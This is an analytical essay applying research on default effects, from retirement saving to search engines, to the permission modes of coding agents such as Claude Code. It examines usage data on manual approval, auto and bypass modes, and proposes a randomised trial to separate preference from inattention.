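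McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein studied defaults as a form of advice in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006). They asked some participants to imagine setting the policy on organ donation. Those who thought people ought to be donors were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned only which default the policymakers had chosen, and inferred from it what the policymakers thought people should do. If defaults reveal the views of whoever set them, following one can be sensible when that person knows more than you do.

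This explanation implies that a default should be weaker when people distrust its source. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a supporting experiment, in which people were less inclined to accept a default if they believed its designer's aims differed from their own.

In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) studied the default as a reference point. They asked people to imagine that a builder had fitted their renovated home with either incandescent or energy-saving light bulbs and had offered to swap them for free. People chose the incandescent bulbs about twice as often when those were already installed. Participants also wrote down their thoughts as they decided. They tended to think of the installed bulb's advantages earlier and to list more of them, so the default changed which considerations came to mind.

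Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three causes. Two trained coders read the description of each study and rated how much its design was likely to make the default look like a recommendation, look like the status quo, or be easier to keep. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but ease made no detectable difference.

The result on ease is weaker than it sounds, because few of the studies made it hard to switch and the coders therefore had little variation to work with. Real policies vary more. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. The ratings also explained little overall. After the researchers accounted for them and for the subject of each study, more than 90% of the variation still reflected real but unexplained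 differences.

### Who resists defaults?

*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) uses savings records for the whole population of Denmark and estimates that about 85% of people were passive savers. When employers automatically paid more into their pensions, these people didn't save less elsewhere, so their total savings rose. The other 15% were active savers, who responded to tax incentives, mostly by moving money between accounts. They tended to be wealthier and to know more about finance.

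Experience can also weaken default effects. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) ran a field experiment, *Are Experienced People Affected by a Pre-set Default Option*, with environmental economists registering for a conference. The researchers varied the default for offsetting the carbon emissions of the economists' journeys. This made no significant difference, presumably because the economists had made up their minds about carbon offsets years earlier.

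The strength of a default effect is hard to separate from the strength of people's existing preferences. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, says that a nudge's influence depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. It doesn't seem to depend on whether the person decides quickly or carefully, or on whether the nudge is disclosed. If this holds for software, announcing a new default, as Anthropic did in August 2026, probably wouldn't weaken its effect much.

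The retirement study fits this less well, since hardly anyone had wanted to put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. But few new employees have a firm view about contribution rates. They may have wanted to save and accepted the default rate and fund because they had no opinion on either.

Default effects also vary with the subject of the choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in decisions about buying products and services, and smaller ones in decisions about the environment. They speculate that people hold environmental preferences more strongly. *Framing the Default* reports experiments on changing jobs and taking medication in which the default effect was weak to non-existent. Most people have something at stake in both decisions and will think about them whichever option is the default.

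### Web search, the closest software case

Most of these studies concern decisions that people make once and then forget. A search engine is more like an agent's permission mode, because people use it every day and can change it in a minute. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with desktop users in the United States, varying how they came to use Google or Microsoft's Bing.

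Researchers required one group of Google users to choose between search engines. Nearly all of them picked Google, and the requirement raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that the trouble of changing a setting is not what keeps most people on Google.

Another group accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks. Their opinion of it improved, and 33% preferred to keep using it after the payments stopped. They could have tried Bing for free at any time, but they had underestimated it and would not have discovered this through their daily routine.

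The researchers also changed some users' default from Google to Bing. Many didn't switch back, even though choices in the active-choice group suggest that most would have picked Google if asked. The researchers attribute this to persistent inattention. A user who types a query into the address bar and gets an acceptable answer has no reason to think about settings.

The results show that defaults matter in software that people use daily, because many users kept the changed default. But the default doesn't fully explain people's existing choice of search engine, since they picked the same one again when they had to choose. That choice depended on beliefs about the alternative that they had formed without ever using it. Someone who has only worked in manual mode may likewise be judging auto mode without experience of it, and the reverse will become more common as new users start in auto mode.

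The experiment is a limited guide to agents, because a poor search result wastes only a few seconds and the user can see that it is poor, while an agent's mistake can be expensive and go unnoticed.

### What this predicts for agents

The table compares the conditions that seem to matter most. The permission-mode column uses Claude Code as the example.

| Condition | Retirement plan | Organ donation | Search engine | Permission mode |
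|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people encounter it | Each payday, at most | Almost never | Many times a day | Several times an hour in manual mode, rarely in auto mode |
| Effort to change it | A form or a call | A click in the experiment, paperwork in many countries | About a minute | A few keystrokes for one session, or an edit to a settings file for good |
| When a poor choice becomes apparent | Decades later | Never, to the person concerned | Usually at once | At once if there are too many prompts, perhaps never if there is too little checking |
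| Whose advice the default resembles | The employer's | The government's | The browser or device maker's | The developer's, or an administrator's |

On the first two rows, a permission mode looks much more like a search engine than a pension. People who work with an agent every day have many chances to notice that the setting doesn't suit them, and changing it takes seconds. Many are programmers, who are used to editing settings files. This suggests a weaker default effect than in retirement saving, especially among people who have used agents for months and know what they want.

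However, users get quick feedback only when a default prompts them too often, which they notice within minutes. If it prompts them too rarely, they may not find out until the agent does damage, which might not happen for months and might not be traceable to the missing prompt. Users therefore probably abandon an unsuitable manual default faster than an unsuitable automatic one. The search experiment suggests the same, since people stayed with a replacement that gave them no reason to complain.

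New users have no settled view of how much checking an agent needs, so they resemble the employees with no opinion on contribution rates more than the economists at their conference. To choose well, they would also have to estimate how often the agent makes a serious mistake, how often a second model would catch it, and how often they would catch it themselves. The Afghan employees kept their default largely to avoid a simpler calculation than this one.

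A default from the company that built the agent also carries some authority. The company has seen far more sessions than any user, so a beginner could reasonably take "auto mode by default" to mean that auto mode is safe enough for ordinary work. Users who suspect that the company mainly wants them to use its product more will probably discount the default, as people did in the experiment on distrust.

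The starting mode may also change how users see the alternative. Someone used to manual mode sees auto mode as giving up control, while someone who has only known auto mode sees manual mode as having to stop every few minutes to approve a test run. The light bulb experiment suggests that these interruptions will be the first thing the auto mode user thinks of when considering manual mode.

If the comparison holds, the default should matter most in a person's first weeks with an agent. Its effect should then fade for people who started in manual mode, as they save rules and try other modes. It should fade more slowly for people who started in auto mode, because fewer of them will ever have a reason to look at the setting.

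## How can a default's effect be told apart from preference?

A programmer who stays in an agent's default mode may want that mode or may never have thought about it, and the usage figures look the same either way. Economists can ask whether changing the setting would have been worth the effort, or compare people who were given opposite defaults. Both methods help interpret these figures, but they work less well for people who come to prefer a mode because they started in it.

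### When is it worth changing the setting?

The simplest model treats a change of setting as a small investment. A user changes the setting if

v × T > c

where v is the time the other mode would save each day, T is the number of days the user expects to go on using the agent, and c is the time it takes to make the change.

A programmer who starts in manual mode and is considering auto mode might get 50 approval requests a day, each taking five seconds to read and answer. Fifty is plausible, since Anthropic says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. Answering them would take 250 seconds a day, or about 83 minutes over 20 working days.

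Changing the setting for one session takes seconds. Even if a lasting change to the settings file takes five minutes, the user recovers that time on the second day, or in six days with only ten prompts a day. The time saved is probably greater, because an unanswered prompt also holds up the agent while the user is doing something else.

Procrastination doesn't explain much here either. Suppose someone counts effort tomorrow as 30% less than the same effort today. Leaving a five-minute change until tomorrow then seems to save them 90 seconds, but it means spending 250 seconds on prompts today, so they should still make the change now.

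On these numbers, nobody who wants auto mode should spend a month in manual mode. But v does not yet include any benefit from the prompts themselves. Suppose the programmer believes that auto mode adds a one-in-1,000 chance each day of a mistake that takes 100 hours to repair. The expected loss is six minutes a day, which is more than the roughly four minutes the prompts take, so the programmer should stay in manual mode. If they put the chance at one in 2,000, the expected loss is three minutes and they should switch. Few users can tell which figure is closer to the truth, so two people with the same work and the same attitude to risk could reasonably choose different modes.

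### What does it mean when someone doesn't switch?

The model assumes that people weigh up the options at all. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, tested something close to this with low-income members of Medicare Part D, the American public insurance scheme for prescription drugs. Members who don't choose a plan are assigned one at random, so some get a plan that suits them and others get one that covers their drugs badly. How well the plan suited people made almost no difference to whether they chose for themselves, even when staying meant they would take substantially less medication. If the effort of switching were the main obstacle, the badly matched people should have switched much more often.

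Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the variation in active choice to passing changes in a person's attention, rather than to lasting differences between attentive and inattentive people. If agent users behave the same way, someone who has ignored the permission setting for six months may change it because a colleague mentioned it. People are probably less likely to stay in manual mode than in the default drug plans the study examined, because manual mode can interrupt them 50 times a day.

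The web search experiment also points to inattention. Allcott and colleagues fitted their results with a model that allowed for switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about the other search engine. They estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users never paid attention to the choice.

A person might stay in manual mode for any of four reasons, and each implies a different way of getting them to move.

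| Why the person stays in manual mode | What would probably get them to switch |
|---|---|
| They prefer it | A change in the product or in their work |
| They haven't thought about it | A question that they have to answer |
| They don't know about auto mode, or misjudge it | A description of it, or a period of using it |
| They trust the developer's choice | A new default, or a recommendation |

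Only people in the top row would use manual mode whichever default the developer had chosen. A count of users in each mode doesn't distinguish between the four kinds of people.

### Comparing two opposite defaults

*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to learn about preferences by observing some people under one default and similar people under the opposite one, so no individual has to face both.

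Let a be the share of people who use an autonomous mode when manual mode is the default, and let b be the share who use it when the autonomous mode is the default. Assume that nobody is contrary, meaning that nobody would reject each mode only when it is the default. Everyone then belongs to one of three groups:

- People who use the autonomous mode under either default. Their share is a, because anyone who leaves manual mode to get autonomy would also keep autonomy if they started with it.
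- People who use manual mode under either default. By the same reasoning, their share is 1 − b.
- People who use whichever mode is the default. Their share is what remains, b − a.

Goldin and Reck call people "consistent" if the default makes no difference to their choice. The share of consistent people who prefer autonomy is

a / (a + 1 − b)

The default-followers' choices don't show what they prefer. If they all prefer manual mode, the share of the whole population that prefers autonomy is a, and if they all prefer autonomy, it is b. The true share is somewhere between a and b.

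The table shows two cases. In both, a is 25%, the share of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The two values of b are invented.

| | b = 85% | b = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy under either default | 25% | 25% |
| Manual mode under either default | 15% | 65% |
| Follow the default | 60% | 10% |
| Prefer autonomy, among consistent people | 62.5% | about 28% |
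| Prefer autonomy, in the whole population | 25% to 85% | 25% to 35% |

If b, the share of people who keep autonomy when it is the default, is 85%, few people reject it, so most people with a firm choice want it. If b is 35%, most people switch back to manual mode. The 25% figure fits either case, so even though three-quarters of sessions started in a stricter mode than bypass, we can't tell whether most users wanted to approve actions by hand.

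### From consistent people to everyone

In the 2018 working-paper version of their study, Goldin and Reck applied the method to the retirement plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they were enrolled automatically. The default therefore made no difference to 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them preferred to be in the plan.

The 77.7% applies to the whole workforce only if default-followers wanted the same things as everyone else, and the pay records suggest that they didn't. Employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher-paid group was also about 40 points more likely to want to save.

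Goldin and Reck tried two corrections. When they assumed that default-followers had the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 75% of the workforce preferred to be in the plan. When they assumed that people override a default only if enough is at stake for them, the estimate was 69%. All of these figures suggest that a majority wanted to save, but the estimated share of default-followers who preferred the plan was about 71% under the first assumption and 56% under the second.

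For agents, it isn't clear whether the correction should go up or down. Experienced programmers may be more likely both to set their own mode and to want autonomy. Or the people with the firmest views may be those who look after production systems and insist on manual mode. In the example with b at 85%, the share of the population that prefers autonomy is between 25% and 62.5% if consistent people like autonomy more than default-followers do, and between 62.5% and 85% if they like it less. Only the second case would show that most users want autonomy.

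### Where the method breaks down for coding agents

The most basic problem is that the 25% figure is for bypass mode, whereas b will be the share of people in auto mode if a developer makes auto mode the default. A programmer who uses bypass mode in a disposable container may not want auto mode on their own laptop. Others would choose auto mode over manual mode but consider bypass mode reckless.

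A researcher could count both modes as "autonomy" at both dates, but then the 25% is too low because it leaves out sessions that had already started in auto mode. If those sessions made up another 10%, a would be 35%. With b still at 85%, the default-following share would fall from 60% to 50%, and the share of consistent people who prefer autonomy would rise from 62.5% to 70%.

The figure also counts sessions, but the method requires a count of users. If ten of 100 users each start six sessions a day in bypass mode and the other 90 each start two a day in manual mode, bypass mode accounts for 60 of the 240 sessions, or 25%, but only 10% of the users. If b is a share of users, a should be too, which makes it 10% in this example. Session counts are also misleading if the default changes how often people start a session, as when one long run in auto mode replaces three short ones.

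Some people's preferred mode depends on the task. A programmer may want bypass mode for an experiment and manual mode for work on a customer database the same day. It would be more useful to ask which mode people want for a particular kind of task than which mode they prefer overall.

A comparison over time also depends on similar people using the same product at both dates. The retirement company came fairly close to this, since employees hired before and after the change appeared similar. Claude Code did not, because besides changing the default in 2026, Anthropic made auto mode easier to select, dropped the classifier charge on several plans and told users about the change. New models had also come out. Any of these could have increased the use of auto mode even if manual mode had stayed the default.

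Some users may also be contrary, although the method assumes that none are. Someone who starts in manual mode might switch to auto because the prompts annoy them, but the same person, starting in auto, might choose manual because the notice about auto mode alarms them. If the number of such users is unknown, the method is much less informative. With b at 85%, the share of the population that prefers autonomy could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and with b at 35%, anywhere from zero to 60%.

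The method also treats a consistent choice as a real preference. But a programmer may choose manual mode under either default because they greatly overrate their ability to spot a dangerous command. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit, which applies to any attempt to infer what people want from what they choose.

Finally, the default must not change which option people want, as it does if users take it as the developer's advice. At the retirement company, employees who had joined without automatic enrolment didn't move their contributions to the new default rate, which suggests that they didn't see it as advice. A similar check is possible for Claude Code, because Enterprise customers still started in manual mode for several weeks after the August change. If the new default worked as advice, more of them should have chosen auto mode in those weeks. But some may have learned from the publicity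 that auto mode existed, so a rise would not prove that they were following advice.

### When the default creates the preference

Suppose a researcher measures the 60-point gap after three months. Some of the default-followers have still never thought about the setting, while others began with no opinion and now prefer the mode they started in. The difference b − a includes both groups. If they had to choose, many in the first group might switch, but the second group would stay.

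In the web search experiment, many people who had accepted payment to use Bing came to prefer it. In a later survey of those who had kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). Finding out that a product is good corrects a mistaken belief, whereas someone who got used to it might have become just as comfortable with the alternative.

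A small change in opinion can lead many people to choose differently if they were close to indifferent. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the typical Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, and $2.99 after some experience with Bing. Beginners with a coding agent may be similarly close to indifferent between permission modes.

Experience doesn't always have this effect. Among Bing users, 16% used Google after a paid trial and a fresh choice, about the same as the 18% among those who only had to choose. Presumably Bing users already knew what Google was like.

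In the Medicare study, people mostly stayed with their plan out of inattention. *Who Makes an Active Choice?* (2020), an early summary by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, reports that only a third of the members the scheme had assigned to a plan had actively switched out of it after five years. That figure alone could reflect either inattention or attachment to the plan. But when the default changed to another plan, 92% moved with it, which they would hardly have done if they were attached to the old one. A later version by the same researchers puts the share at 96%.

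With an agent, people may also arrange their work around the starting mode. A programmer who starts in auto mode might get used to giving the agent long tasks, or to running several agents at once, and stop tracking individual commands. Switching to manual mode would then be much more disruptive than in the first week. A programmer who starts in manual mode might build up allow rules that remove most of the tedious prompts, and see little reason to change. After a few months, each could be right about which mode suits them, even though each might have been just as happy if they had started in the other.

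I give less weight to these acquired preferences than to the search users' revised opinion of Bing. Users can find out in two weeks whether a search engine is any good, but in a month with an agent they mostly learn how convenient a mode is. If auto mode caused a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, about 98% of users would see none in 20 working days. If it caused one on one day in 100, about 82% would still see none, so most users couldn't tell from their own experience which rate was the true one.

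### A trial that could separate the explanations

A developer could answer most of these questions by randomising the starting mode for new users and letting them change it whenever they liked. The experiment would ideally exclude existing users, who have already formed habits under an earlier default.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First session | A random third start in manual mode, a third start in auto mode, and a third must choose |
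| Weeks 1 to 8 | The developer records which mode people use and what work they hand over |
| Start of week 9 | The default changes to the opposite mode for a random half of each default group; modes that users have saved themselves stay in place |
| End of week 12 | Everyone must choose a mode, with nothing preselected |

The developer could keep improving the product during the trial, as long as every group got the same updates, prices and messages on the same day. Bypass mode would have to be equally available to all three groups. Colleagues who share settings or review each other's code should probably be in the same group, because one person's starting mode could affect how the others work.

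The group that chooses at the start shows what people want before they have any experience. The wording of that choice matters, since a label such as "recommended" would reintroduce a default. The vaccination experiment in *Time is Knowledge* (2024) is a useful model. Participants in one version read that they already had an appointment, and those in another read that they had none. In the active-choice version, they read a neutral description and saw no preset answer. The paper also uses response times, and its method still works if choosing the default is quicker merely because it takes fewer clicks. An agent trial could record response times too, because someone who picks a mode at once may have a firmer preference than someone who hesitates.

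The reversal in week 9 serves the same purpose as the change of default in the Medicare study. The final choice then shows whether any remaining difference between the groups was only inattention. If one explanation accounted for nearly everyone's behaviour, the results would look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Weeks 1 to 8 | After the reversal | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | Groups end up in similar modes | People change back | Similar in all groups |
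| Inattention | People keep the mode they started in | People stay in the new mode | Similar in all groups |
| Preference formed by use | People keep the mode they started in | People change back | Differs by starting mode |
| Deference to the developer | People keep the mode they started in | People stay in the new mode | Follows the latest default |

Real users would fit a mixture of these explanations, but the trial could still estimate how much each contributes. Suppose that after eight weeks, 85% of the auto group and 25% of the manual group are using auto mode. Suppose also that, among people whose default never changed, 70% of those who started in auto and 40% of those who started in manual pick auto at the final choice. Requiring a choice has then removed half of the 60-point gap. The remaining 30 points reflect either experience or deference, and the results from the reversed groups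 help to show which.

To make the results clearer, the developer could tell a random half of participants that their starting mode was randomly assigned. If the default affects them less, the others were probably taking it as advice. The developer could also remind some people in the manual group that auto mode exists, to distinguish those who don't know about it from those who don't want it.

To learn about default-followers in particular, Goldin and Reck suggest varying how easily people fall in with the default without changing what they want. In their invented example, customers decide whether to share data with a company. Ordinarily, 40% share when the default is not to share, and 65% share when the default is to share. When the choice is made easier, the figures are 45% and 50%. The share of default-followers falls from 25% to 5%, so another 20% of customers are now choosing for themselves.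 Sharing when it isn't the default rises by 5 points, so a quarter of these additional choosers wanted to share. With an agent, the developer could show a plain menu of modes to a random half of users at the start of each session. A prompt that promotes auto mode wouldn't work, since it might change people's preferences.

The search experiment shows how a trial can lose participants. Allcott and colleagues had 2,354 people install their browser extension, but only 1,461 remained in the final analysis, and the share who completed the study differed slightly between groups. In an agent trial, the people who drop out of the manual group may be those the prompts annoyed. The developer would need to count everyone assigned to each group, including those who stopped using the product, or manual mode would look more popular than it was.

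The trial would have to measure what people delegate as well as which mode they use, because someone may keep auto mode and still give the agent only small jobs.

A trial with about 1,600 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% choosing auto mode. Finding out which mode is safer would take many more people. If one user in 1,000 had a serious accident during the trial in one group and two in 1,000 in the other, the developer would need roughly 23,500 people per group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

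## What do users do with the settings they are given?

According to Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, newer users let about 20% of their sessions run without approving anything by hand. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Many users clearly moved away from the manual default, but their reasons are much harder to establish.

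### Approving less, interrupting more

The figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. "Newer" users are those with fewer than 50 sessions. The 40% includes sessions in manual mode where saved rules covered everything the agent did, so it is not the share of sessions in bypass mode.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both trends to users switching from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions are a sign that people are still paying attention.

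The reasons for interrupting support this only in part. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent mid-turn in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. They may be watching those turns closely and finding nothing wrong, or they may not be watching.

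Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users configuring the product to suit preferences they already had. In a footnote, it adds that the default pushes new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift in how people supervise may reflect the product's design. In this data, a programmer who wanted automatic approval on the first day but took three weeks to find the setting looks the same as one whose trust grew over three weeks.

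Developers who build agents on Anthropic's API, where their own software determines when a person must approve an action, show a similar pattern. A human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. So people may check fewer individual steps on long tasks whatever Claude Code's default is. But Anthropic couldn't see how experienced these developers were, and the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

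### Why the curve doesn't measure the effect of experience

Very few people reach 750 sessions with an agent as quickly as the users in Anthropic's study did, so their behavior is not enough to conclude that 750 sessions make a person twice as willing to let an agent run. Anthropic published the study 152 days after the earliest sign-up date it covers, so even the earliest users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750.

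Heavy users are more likely than others to run several agents at once, which affects how they feel about approval prompts. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by researchers working for OpenAI, also found that heavy users were more likely to run long tasks and several agents at once. Someone with four agents working in parallel has good reason to turn off approval prompts, however long they have used the product.

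In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, instructions from users the model rated as novices led to about five actions each, while those from experts led to about twelve. The gap appeared within every kind of work. An expert in manual mode could therefore face more than twice as many approval prompts per instruction as a novice, starting with the first session.

These differences between people could produce the whole curve even if no one changed their habits. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent. Two hundred are enthusiasts who auto-approve 45% of their sessions from the first day, and the other 800 auto-approve 14%. Most of the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, but hardly anyone else does.

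| | Enthusiasts | Others | Average share auto-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the first session | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| People at the 750th session | 180 | 20 | 42% |

The numbers are invented, but they roughly match Anthropic's curve.

People who quit can also distort the result in either direction. If some users leave because of the prompts while others turn them off and stay, sessions with many approvals become rarer among experienced users, and the curve rises. If impatient users quit before they learn that they can turn the prompts off, the remaining users tolerate prompts unusually well, and the curve understates how many people wanted fewer prompts.

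The curve also doesn't separate experience from calendar date. Nobody who signed up after 19 September could have 750 sessions by October, so the data at the experienced end come from later months, when both the models and the product had improved. A newcomer in January might have been more willing to auto-approve than one in September.

Anthropic could remove some of these problems by following the same people from their first session and comparing those who joined in different months. That would show how individuals move away from a manual default. But everyone in the data started with the same default, so even a perfect curve couldn't show what they would have done with a different one.

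### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic also argues that people delegate less than current models could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly, nearly doubling to over 45 minutes by January 2026. If better models alone had caused the growth, Anthropic reasons, these turns should have jumped in length with each release. It concludes that other causes contributed, such as growing trust and more ambitious tasks, and that the models could already have done more than users asked.

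Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own employees doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. In practice, 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or less.

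Anthropic warns that the last two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's number is how long the task would take a human and the other is how long the agent runs. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. A 50% success rate also means half the attempts fail, so a user who keeps the agent to shorter tasks isn't necessarily underusing it.

The employee data is also ambiguous because people intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes, and the doubled success rate suggests that it was making fewer. If so, delegation kept up with capability and there was no overhang.

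The turn data became less clear after mid-January, when the longest turns grew somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. That is reasonable, but if such changes can shorten the longest turns, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn. The median turn barely changed, and an argument about what people in general delegate shouldn't depend so heavily on the longest one in a thousand turns.

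An independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), shows similar durations. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Its median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and its 99.9th-percentile turn 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters who work in public, so they probably differ from Anthropic's average customer, but they also had many short turns and a few very long ones.

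The two studies disagree about whether Claude Code or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic's view that the agent limits its own autonomy by asking questions is therefore less certain than its data on turn length.

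Codex users have also been delegating bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't measure permission settings, and the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period. Still, users will evidently delegate large tasks to an agent that sometimes stops for approval, as Codex does by default when it needs to leave its sandbox.

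The Codex study also shows that use varies widely between groups of users. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of individual customers active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3% of customers in organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that model capability alone can't explain such large gaps, and they point to access to files, managers' expectations, skills and arrangements for reviewing the work.

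Anthropic similarly concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by stopping when it is uncertain, users by changing how they supervise as they gain trust, and the product by what it requires them to approve. The February study covered several model releases and users with very different amounts of experience, but only one default, so it was least able to measure the product's contribution.

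### What people changed in their settings

By June 2026, a majority of Claude Code users had loosened its permissions at least once. Anthropic reported this in August, when it announced auto mode as the new default. It cited this finding and users' very high approval rate for individual prompts to argue that manual review had become a habit.

| What users did | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
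| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Many of the allow rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run any code, which it considers almost equivalent. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had let the agent run almost anything. If they are percentages of those who wrote rules, about 24% of active users had done so.

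The security company UpGuard (2026) offers a partial check. In January, it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The table shows how many files allowed each command to run with any arguments.

| Allowed command | What the agent can do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files and run other commands on them | 29.0% |
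| `rm` | Delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from, or upload to, any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

Between 14.5% and 31.5% of files allowed at least one of the last three, depending on how much they overlap. That range is well below 48%, but Anthropic also reports growth of about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, 48% in June would have been roughly 27% in mid-January, so UpGuard's figures fit both interpretations.

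UpGuard's sample is also biased, because developers normally keep these files off GitHub. It may contain an unusual number of people who are careless or have nothing to hide. Developers who never saved a rule would mostly have no such file, so the sample mostly misses the users who stick most closely to the default. UpGuard also counts each file as one user, although a developer can have a separate file for every project.

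Hardly anyone had tightened the settings; only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. UpGuard concludes that developers put convenience ahead of security, but the approval prompt probably also contributed, because it makes manual mode easier to loosen than to tighten. Users can save a "yes" for future commands with a single choice in the prompt, but to save a "no" they have to write a rule themselves.

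A saved "yes" may not be a considered preference either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be tired of the question. If a programmer allows every Python command at the end of a long afternoon, that setting still applies on the following days.

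Researchers could learn more by linking agents' rules to the work they do. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using configuration files to compare repositories that give agents high autonomy with those that supervise them closely. This could show whether repositories with looser rules also have larger changes or less review. But teams choose their own rules, so the comparison would have the same weakness as the experience curve.

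### Did the manual default hold people back?

The June figures could mean that the default had little effect. If the 49.5% and the 62% refer to the same population, then at least 62% of users had loosened their permissions in one of these ways, and some of the rest may have used accept-edits or auto mode. Even among newcomers, a fifth of sessions ran without manual approval. By comparison, half of the employees in the well-known retirement study hadn't joined an opt-in plan.

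However, the 62% includes everyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. Someone who did so for a test command in March, and has approved everything else by hand since, counts the same as someone who always works in bypass mode.

Arguably, though, users kept the default for most of their work. Three-quarters of sessions in June didn't start in bypass mode, and among people who had already run 750 sessions, nearly 60% of sessions still involved some manual approval. Changing the mode takes seconds, so if most users had wanted an agent that never asked for approval, they would probably have switched faster.

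This case has a similar weakness. A single approval in a session of a hundred actions excludes that session from the auto-approved group, so the other three-quarters of sessions include some that started in auto or accept-edits mode, or in manual mode with very broad rules.

A fairly small number of people could also account for the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, if sessions are anywhere near as concentrated among users as Cursor use is. The most engaged 10% of Cursor users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, roughly 17 times as many per person as everyone else.

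The two readings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish changing the mode from changing the rules within it. Most users seem to have relaxed manual mode one command at a time, while a smaller number abandoned it. The default therefore mattered, but it didn't bind users. It set where they started, and each prompt then gave them a reason to loosen it and a button to do so. We don't know how much the default slowed them down.

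### How developers supervise their agents

Developers' accounts suggest that approval prompts are a minor part of how they keep control. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. All had at least three years of professional experience.

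Of the 13 developers, nine used agents in their own area of expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others worked in unfamiliar areas and let the agent lead. They didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results, and two of them refused to let it install extra packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing system.

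They also kept each assignment small. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but they never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Such small assignments limit delegation more tightly than most permission modes do, because the agent soon runs out of instructions. A developer could work this way in bypass mode and still decide nearly everything that matters.

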